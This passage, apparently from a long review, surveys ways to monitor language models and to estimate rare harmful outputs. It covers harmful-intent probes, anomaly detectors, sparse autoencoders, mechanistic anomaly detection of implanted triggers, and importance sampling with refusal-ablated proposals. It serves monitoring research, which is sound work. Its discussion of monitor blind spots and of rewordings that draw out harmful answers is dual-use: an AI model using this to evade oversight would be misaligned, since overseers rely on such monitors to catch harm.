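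Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position's loss in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the average score over the last 16 tokens and τ is a constant. Positions with low average scores then add little to the loss, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a large penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents a single unusually high score from causing the whole conversation to be flagged. The weighting and the averaging each reduced the share of attacks that got past the probe, and using both reduced it the most.

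*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that such probes still rely too much on keywords, so a harmless discussion between biologists can set them off. The paper's probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so several windows have to support an alarm. Its training also penalises uneven scores, but only in harmless conversations. Harmful conversations may contain a request in one place and further details much later, and applying the penalty to them as well often made detection worse.

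This method improved the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes, with the false alarm rate fixed at 1%. Some other gains were small. In chemistry tests with Llama 3.1, a score that emphasises low false alarm rates rose from 78.93% to 81.68%, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs.

The requirement for several windows may be weaker than it sounds. As written, the formula ends a new window at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One extremely high score affects 16 windows and could fill all eight places by itself. This makes it harder to tell why the method works, although the measured improvement is still valid. He and colleagues acknowledge that long harmless conversations full of technical terms remain a problem, because they can produce high scores at many points.

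In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) changed the labels themselves. They divided records of AI agents at work into chunks containing a single request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk using the text before it as context. They then trained a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, on about a million labelled chunks.

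This probe, called Iris Cyber Probe, is stateful, meaning that it carries information forward from earlier tokens. Its internal state h changes at each token according to

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜcₜ

where the probe calculates the new content cₜ and the gate gₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token's activations. (The state is a list of numbers, each with its own gate.) This works like a moving average that learns a different α for every token. If the gate stays near zero through thousands of lines of harmless code, the probe can still remember a suspicious request that came before them. The design therefore allows for harm that occurs in one passage but makes sense only in the light of an earlier one.

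To test the labels, Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one with a label for each chunk and one with a single label for each record. The table shows the pair trained at the lowest learning rate. The scores cover only false alarm rates up to 10%, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance while 1 is perfect.

| Task | Chunk labels | Whole-record labels |
|---|---|---|
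| Finding harmful requests | 0.900 | 0.641 |
| Finding harmful actions or answers | 0.863 | 0.614 |
| Telling harmful records from harmless ones | 0.947 | 0.958 |

Probes trained on whole records were slightly better at recognising that a record contained harm but much worse at locating the harm within it. This makes sense because a high score anywhere in a harmful record lowers their training loss, even if that score falls on a polite refusal. A developer who tested only whether probes recognise harmful records would choose the wrong probe for stopping an agent before it acts.

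With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation records, Iris Cyber Probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, compared with 83.3% for a similar probe with no memory and 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model acting as a monitor. Among 2,828 harmful records, Iris Cyber Probe raised its first alarm before the first harmful chunk in 279, during that chunk in 1,586, and only after the chunk had ended in 795. It raised no alarm in the other 168.

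The probe also flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful records, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. Some of the apparent false alarms in harmful records were probably labelling mistakes, because the researchers read some of the flagged chunks and many appeared to be harmful. The probe's memory might also have made it more likely to flag anything that came after a harmful request.

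All the monitors still tended to do worse on chunks with more text before them. However, only 29 records had more than about 128,000 preceding tokens, and the longer records also differed in content.

The test also excluded some of the hardest cases. When the judging model's reasoning could lead to either verdict, the model left the chunk unlabelled, and the chunk counted in neither the training loss nor the test results. The 93.1% therefore applies to harm that the judge could identify with confidence, and it doesn't measure how well the probe detects kinds of harm that nobody has labelled.

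## Can an anomaly detector find what nobody labelled?

An anomaly detector needs no labelled examples of danger. It learns what normal data look like and flags whatever is different, so in principle it could catch something new. But it works only if dangerous cases are unusual in the representation the detector uses, and a case that looks very unusual to a person may not be unusual there.

### When unfamiliar images look more likely

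One natural design is a detector that uses a generative model to assign each input a probability density, or likelihood, and flags inputs with low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a generative model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood as the number of bits the model needs to encode each of an image's 3,072 colour values, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.464 bits per value, while photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset needed only 2.389. Over a whole image the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the likelihood of a typical house-number photograph was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house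 numbers.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, traced this to the simplicity of the images. When they averaged the colours in images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose steadily until each image was a single colour. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was below −0.9 across a range of datasets.

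Their remedy takes the number of bits the model needs to encode an image and subtracts the number a general-purpose compressor needs, so that an image no longer counts as normal just because it is simple. They measured the improvement by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Glow's AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers, but only from 0.582 to 0.736 for CIFAR-100, which has photographs in the same style as the training images but of different subjects. A dangerous request in ordinary English is probably more like the CIFAR-100 case, since it differs from harmless requests in subject and not in style.

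Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found the preference for simple images in several kinds of network, including some not designed to estimate density. They also trained three models on a single image, the CIFAR-10 photograph to which models trained on the full dataset assigned the lowest likelihood. Two of the three still ranked simple images as most likely, in nearly the same order as before. A correction like that of Serrà and colleagues left this ranking largely intact, so it can improve detection without removing the bias.

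Researchers are still working on fixes. The method in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) distorts an input more the less it resembles a bank of normal examples. This lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images without retraining the model. The problem may be less serious outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines tabular data, where the problem rarely appears.

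### High density is not the same as typical

A second explanation is that the input with the highest probability density can be very untypical. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is then proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from a blank image whose values are all 0, so the blank image has the highest density. But r² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so r is nearly always close to √3072, or about 55.4. The blank image has about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density of a typical sample, yet a random draw will essentially never land near it because the region around it has so little volume.

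Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging an input x when

|−log p(x) − H| > ε

Here H is the average of −log p over normal data, and ε sets the tolerance. The test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. In the bell-curve example, the left side equals |r² − 3072|/2, so the test easily catches the blank image. The test succeeded on many of the difficult pairs of image collections, although results for the same pair varied drastically between generative models. More recently, *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reported significant gains from applying the test to single images with a newer type of model.

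An anomaly can still pass by having an average likelihood. An image with one value of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else is exactly the typical distance from the centre, though no random draw would ever produce it. Something similar could happen with real images. Lu and colleagues added noise to the house numbers, so faint that it raised the variance of their pixels only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, and their likelihood fell below that of CIFAR-10. Slightly fainter noise would presumably make the two equal, and the test would then miss the house numbers. (The result also counts against an earlier explanation by Nalisnick and colleagues, which attributed the high likelihood of house numbers partly to their low variance.)

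### Unusual in which representation?

A better generative model wouldn't settle the matter, because density depends on how we describe the data. Suppose a factory makes square tiles whose sides are equally likely to have any length up to 10 cm. Every tile has the same density if we measure by side length. If we measure the same tiles by area, one with 1 cm sides has nine times the density of one with 9 cm sides, because the small tiles fall within a narrower range of areas.

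In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show that, under weak assumptions, some reversible change in how the data is described makes the density equal everywhere. Neither low density nor the typicality test can then single out any input. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that developers have to state explicitly what they mean by an anomaly, because the data alone can't determine it.

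Many detectors instead measure distance in a trained network's features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs using its features. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the normal data relative to how much those data vary in each direction. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats.

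Even when a network has learned the relevant features, many irrelevant ones can obscure them. In larger networks, Li and colleagues improved detection by over ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. But they needed examples of the anomalies to find those directions, and keeping the best directions for one kind of anomaly made others harder to detect.

### Sparse autoencoders and rare concepts

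A language model stores many concepts as overlapping patterns in the same list of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations a into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then uses z to build a reconstruction â of the original. The entries of z are its features, and ideally each one stands for a single concept. Training minimises the average of

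‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

where the squared term penalises errors in the reconstruction and λ controls how strongly training pushes features towards zero. A typical example turns 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active at once. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, which is just what an anomaly detector needs, but they can only reveal concepts that have a feature.

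Because the loss is an average, rare concepts have little influence on it. If a feature lowers the loss by g whenever its concept appears, and the concept appears in a fraction p of inputs, the average falls by p × g. With room for M features, training will tend to favour the M concepts with the highest p × g. If g is the same for every concept and the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i, capturing a concept ten times rarer takes a dictionary (the full set of features) ten times as large. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the size of the dictionary without knowing how many features the model contains. They therefore have no easy way to tell how many concepts they have left out.

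Real dictionaries are less predictable than this calculation suggests. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched features to labelled attributes in bird photographs and found that how well they matched depended partly on how common the attribute was. Purple underparts were rare, and none of the four images retrieved for the matching feature showed them. In one design, matches improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but in another they peaked at 512 and then got worse.

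In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to build detectors for six language models from safe examples alone. One design groups the safe examples into clusters, keeps only the features most often active in safe data, and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. The researchers compared their designs with older methods, setting each threshold to flag 5% of safe cases. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the best detector for each model caught 46–73% of unsafe cases. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 91–96%.

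That is a respectable result for a detector that has never seen an unsafe example. For Gemma 4 26B, keeping only 25 features raised the detector's AUROC from 0.766 to 0.856. However, dropping the less common features could create a blind spot, because a feature that is active only during a rare danger would add nothing to the score once dropped.

The detectors also flagged harmless text of kinds absent from training. When Chen and colleagues added two such kinds, the false alarm rate was between 12% and 92%, depending on the model. Adjusting the scores within each cluster reduced it to at most 4.1%. The adjustment used labels for only 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, but it requires examples of the dangers in question, which the method was meant to work without.

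### What compression removes

Compressing a larger network can produce a small monitor that needs little compute. Pruning sets some of the network's parameters to zero, while quantisation stores them less precisely. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image-recognition networks for each level of pruning and compared them with uncompressed ones on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

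| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of parameters pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 8-bit fixed-point quantisation | 76.46% | 119 |
| 50% of parameters pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 90% of parameters pruned | 72.60% | 637 |

At the paper's significance level, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance alone, so 30% pruning has only a slight effect. The effect of 90% pruning is clearly real. Some classes did better than average after pruning, but the losses were larger and fell on fewer classes. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this damage, since the second and third rows have the same accuracy but very different numbers of affected classes.

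With 90% pruning, the networks' most common answer changed for about 10% of test images. These images were already hard, and uncompressed networks got only about 40% of them right. People who examined a sample judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes, and found wrong or inadequate labels on 20%. Both figures were 9% for the other images. Some of what pruning removes was therefore not worth keeping, but telling a dangerous request from a harmless one often depends on fine distinctions.

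These experiments cover pruning and quantisation in image networks. They don't test distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, so they are only indirect evidence about distilled monitors.

### Did the model answer for the usual reason?

An input can look ordinary while the model processes it in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for this by asking whether an output arose for the normal internal reasons. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, proposed it in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

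Christiano's example is an AI model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. The proposed detector would find an explanation of how the model produces its normal predictions, then check whether that explanation still accounts for a new prediction.

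This could help with implanted triggers, because a detector that examines each input as it arrives doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance. ARC expects detecting a trigger when it appears in an input to be radically easier than finding it beforehand by studying the model. But Christiano acknowledged that ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding explanations might be impossible. ARC's overview of its research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

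EleutherAI, a research group, has tested more practical versions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained another set, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names. The table shows the AUROC averaged over detectors for four tasks on which both models had learned the odd behaviour.

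| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic. On Llama's other five tasks, the average scores were all close to chance or below it, but Llama hadn't learned the odd behaviour on three of them, so there was nothing to detect. The population task was also unusually hard, because the correct answers were nearly all "true" in the detectors' training data and "false" in the test. The sentiment task gives clearer evidence that the detectors failed.

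The detectors worked best when the normal and odd cases were far apart in the model's activations, so they again depended on anomalies looking unusual in the chosen representation. Using sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations didn't help, and the two sets of detector scores correlated at 0.99. Some detectors came closer to the original idea by estimating how much each internal component affected the answer, but EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that these did not consistently beat methods that only looked at activations.

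EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* called the results discouraging and said the team was giving the work lower priority. I think that's a fair judgement of these methods, but the results are weaker evidence about Christiano's proposal, because none of the detectors had an explanation of the model's normal behaviour to check against.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a good detector struggles when danger is very rare. Let p be the share of cases that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags, and f its false alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is

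ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

With one dangerous case per million and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that catches every dangerous case still raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. In a system that handles a billion queries a day, that is about a million false alarms a day. If each took a minute to check, over 2,000 people would have to work eight-hour days to find the 1,000 dangerous cases.

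This would be expensive but perhaps not impossible for a large company. At the 5% false alarm rate Chen and colleagues used, however, even their highest detection rate, 72.5%, would mean about 69,000 false alarms for every danger caught, and checking them would take over 100,000 people.

AUROC hides this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce too many false alarms to be practical. The detector with the highest AUROC on Llama 3 8B scored 0.937 but caught only 46% of unsafe cases at a 5% false alarm rate. Its detection rate at one false alarm per million could be far lower. Measuring that would take millions of safe examples, and Chen and colleagues had about 206,000 per model. Even if a detector flagged none of those, we could say with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate was below about 15 in a million.

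A cascade, in which a second monitor checks whatever the first one flags, would reduce false alarms. If the second monitor also had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, only about one false alarm would remain for each dangerous case. But a second anomaly detector would probably share many of the first one's mistakes, because both flag unfamiliar text, including harmless conversations about new topics. A monitor that assesses the content of the flagged text is likely to be more useful.

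The ratio of false alarms to real ones also falls when dangerous cases are more common. If one in 1,000 cases is dangerous, a detector that catches them all and has a 0.1% false alarm rate raises about one false alarm for each real one. An anomaly detector may therefore be practical for a small group of high-risk AI agents even if it would be impractical for all of a chatbot's traffic.

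## How can a failure too rare to observe be forecast or measured?

A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each of 1,000 independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A developer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. For n trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

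A rate of 0.3% would mean 3 million failures a day in a system that handles a billion queries daily. Under the rule of three, it would take about 3 billion trials without a failure to show that failures average less than one a day. The rule assumes only that the trials are independent, that they come from the same distribution as real use, and that whoever checks them would recognise a failure. Newer methods need far fewer trials because they measure how close each trial came to a failure, but they rely on more assumptions.

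### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. They used no jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. They first took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

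| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very accurate judge makes some mistakes in 10,000 answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The Olmo results suggest that the judge's error rate is lower than this. Even if every flagged Olmo answer were a mistake, and the mistakes were spread evenly over requests, the rate would be about one in 50,000. At that rate, mistakes would account for only 18% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the rise to 74% is probably real, unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's answers.

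This experiment required over 3 million answers per model, but it could still miss rarer failures. By the rule of three, a request with no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts could have up to a 0.03% chance of producing one each time.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled response to it shows a given harmful behaviour. It can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas a single answer is either harmful or harmless. Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

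They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score

s = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. They then borrow from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent samples tends to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. For high scores, this means that

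log P(s > x) = ax + b

where a is negative. Let sₙ be the score that one query in n exceeds. Putting x = sₙ makes the probability 1/n, so

−log n = a sₙ + b, and therefore sₙ = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints log n − b in the last step, which appears to be a sign slip.) If pₙ is the elicitation probability that corresponds to sₙ, then

−log pₙ = exp(−sₙ) = exp(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −log pₙ shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

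Suppose that 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and 0.1% have one above 10⁻⁵. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the size of the exponent by 5/6, from 6 to 5. Two more tenfold steps reduce it to 5 × (5/6)², or about 3.47, so the forecast for the top 0.001% of queries is 10⁻³·⁴⁷, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Continuing the same pattern to one query in a billion gives about 2%.

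Small errors in the test greatly affect this forecast. If the threshold for the top 0.1% were 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, the forecast for the top 0.001% would be almost four times as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the 0.1% threshold depends on a single query. Jones and colleagues reduce the problem by fitting the line to the ten highest scores instead of two points, but they acknowledge that the forecasts remain sensitive to which queries the test contains.

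They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 AI-written queries for each topic. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

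The Gumbel forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The Gumbel method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Overestimating is safer, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

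A deployment can also be risky even if no single query is especially dangerous, because small risks add up over many queries. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure in a deployment. Their forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for forecasts using the bell curve.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. But a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and searched them for a keyword that indicated the harmful information. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, but the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation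 probability would exceed one half only 75% of the time.

The forecasts assume that the tail is regular, meaning that the same line describes both the test queries and more dangerous ones not in the test. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with how a language model's loss falls during training, which supports the shape but doesn't prove it. If the true tail were heavier, the forecasts would be too low. The deployments in their experiments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, so a forecast for a billion queries would go far beyond the evidence.

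### Importance sampling

The forecast also needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and 100 answers can't measure a probability of 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling estimates a small probability by sampling from a distribution where the event is common and reweighting the results. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, called the proposal. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, let Q(x) be the same for the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from k sampled answers is

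(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

An answer that the proposal makes 5,000 times more likely counts for only 1/5,000, so the exaggeration cancels out on average.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁴, and the proposal makes every harmful answer exactly 5,000 times more likely, so half its answers are harmful. Of 500 samples from the proposal, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is (250 × 1/5,000)/500 = 10⁻⁴, with a typical relative error of about 4.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million answers for the same precision, and 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

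Angell and colleagues build the proposals by finding a direction in the model's activations that is closely tied to refusal and partly removing it while the model writes. They can also blend the proposal's token probabilities with the original model's, or switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. Both changes keep the proposal close to the original and so make the importance weights less variable.

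Real proposals don't raise every harmful answer's probability by the same factor, so the saving was much smaller than in the ideal example. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method worked for harmful requests, and for flattery and made-up facts in response to innocent ones. But the comparison for harmful requests left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it is weak evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000.

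Importance sampling needs a proposal that produces every kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are in English and half are in computer code. The proposal produces the English ones half the time but the code ones only once in 100,000 answers. A run of 500 samples then has a 99.5% chance of containing no harmful code, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the other 0.5% of runs, one harmful code answer gets a weight of 5 and makes the estimate about 100 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but nearly every run gives one that is too low, and the developer cannot tell this from the samples.

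Angell and colleagues also used the method to study how wording affects risk. They had the AI model Grok 3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Some rewordings changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. Picking the most dangerous of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates these differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed that wording matters. With 100 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the most dangerous rewordings.

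So a low estimate for one wording reveals little about how the model will respond to other people who want the same thing. Angell and colleagues therefore combine estimates from many queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is about

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

With 30% of the reworded requests as the test set, this gave accurate predictions for the other 70%. The test was fairly easy because a random split can put rewordings of the same request in both sets. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any level above the highest in the test set, so forecasting more dangerous queries still requires an assumption about the tail.

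### How faithful are the proposals?

Xun and colleagues built PosteriorBench from a billion short replies to test how well proposals reproduce a model's real failures. It contains 21 prompt-behaviour pairs, such as a profane word in an explanation of a slang phrase. Each pair has enough real examples to compare a proposal's failures directly with the original model's.

The researchers found no method that was both efficient and faithful. Writing a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) was efficient, but the failures it produced were unrepresentative however many candidate prompts they tried. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour came closer, but finding those examples took a lot of ordinary sampling. More elaborate training methods from earlier papers generally did no better than simple fine-tuning.

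Steering the activations produced the behaviour often enough on 12 of the 21 tasks and never did on the other nine. Success depended more on the type of behaviour than on its rarity. Across a larger set of prompts, steering always worked for profanity and Chinese characters but always failed for mentions of goblins or ChatGPT. On the slang task, a sample reply from the steered model was gibberish mixed with swearing, while the original model's real failures were ordinary explanations that happened to include a swear word.

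The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate is roughly

exp(KL) / (share of the proposal's answers that show the behaviour)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the proposal's failures from the real ones. On the slang task, KL was about 3.1 for a fine-tuned model and 25.1 for one with a special prompt. If half the answers showed the behaviour in each case, the fine-tuned model would need about 44 samples and the prompted one about 160 billion.

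Xun and colleagues then used the proposals to estimate each behaviour's probability from 960 answers. Estimates from the best prompting methods were typically wrong by a factor of about 20 to 90. Fine-tuning reduced the error to a factor of about 4 at its largest budget, and to just over 3 when the researchers also blended the proposal with the original model. Proposals that needed more samples than they got mostly underestimated the probability, which could falsely reassure a developer.

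Even fine-tuning was a poor way here to measure how common a behaviour was. At the largest compute budget, ordinary sampling to find training examples used roughly 3 million of the 4 million or so model runs per task. A behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would appear about 30 times in those samples, and counting the appearances would give its probability to within about 18%. Fine-tuning may still help a developer who wants more examples to study.

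The methods did worse on two behaviours that needed an AI judge instead of a simple text search. The methods that use less compute also gave unfaithful proposals on much larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, so model size alone doesn't explain the poor results.

### Recombining activations

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Activation extrapolation applies the same idea to ordinary networks. It uses the activations on common inputs to estimate how often a rare output would occur, so it doesn't need to find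 an input that causes that output.

Wu and Hilton's version records the final activations for n random inputs and splits each set into two parts, a and b. It then combines every a with every b to make n² synthetic activations and calculates what share of them would produce the rare output. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. A sorting trick avoids checking them one at a time.

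Suppose the output occurs only when a and b both exceed 3, and each independently follows a standard bell curve. Each exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so both do with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Of the 65,536 inputs, about 88 will have a high a and about 88 a high b, but there is an 89% chance that none will have both. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 88² = 7,744 have both values above 3. This fraction matches the true probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

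The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but Wu and Hilton choose them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If high values of a and b coincided ten times as often as independence implies, the estimate in the example would still be 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which would be ten times too low. The method also needs both parts to contribute to the output. For a probability of 10⁻⁸, it needs about 10,000 inputs if the parts contribute equally, but about 100 million if only one contributes, which is no better than ordinary sampling.

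Wu and Hilton tested it on language models with one, two and four layers. They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, and estimated how often the model's top prediction would be a particular token. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model. The table shows the methods' squared logarithmic errors converted into the factor by which estimates were typically off.

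| Method | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, choosing each input token independently | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, by a random walk through inputs | 6 | 5 |

The constant guess represents ordinary sampling, which would almost never find these outputs within the budget. Importance sampling did best overall, and activation extrapolation also did better than the constant guess. All these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer facing an unknown danger wouldn't have those probabilities.

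Activation extrapolation improved with far more samples, but its error levelled off above that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption. They remain interested in activation extrapolation because it doesn't have to find a failure first, and because developers might be able to train a model to lower the estimated probability directly.

### Multilevel splitting

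Another approach reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Multilevel splitting needs a graded score that shows how close a sample is to the event. If L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are rising score levels and the event occurs at L_K, then

P(event) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K given score ≥ L_K₋₁)

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to a language model's final activations. The score is the target token's logit (the number the model converts into a probability) minus the highest logit of any other token. When the score reaches zero, the target becomes the model's top prediction.

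The method starts with 2,000 samples of activations. It sets the first level so that about 40% of them pass, discards the others and replaces them with copies of the survivors. It then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the level, and repeats the process with a higher level. After 15 levels, the estimated probability is about 0.4¹⁵, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. If the samples at every level were independent, the estimate's typical error would be about 11%, and ordinary sampling would need over 80 million inputs to match that.

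The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the method attempts 900 moves per sample at each level, or 27 million across all samples and 15 levels. Each move requires running only the model's last step, but the method still takes considerably more computation than activation extrapolation.

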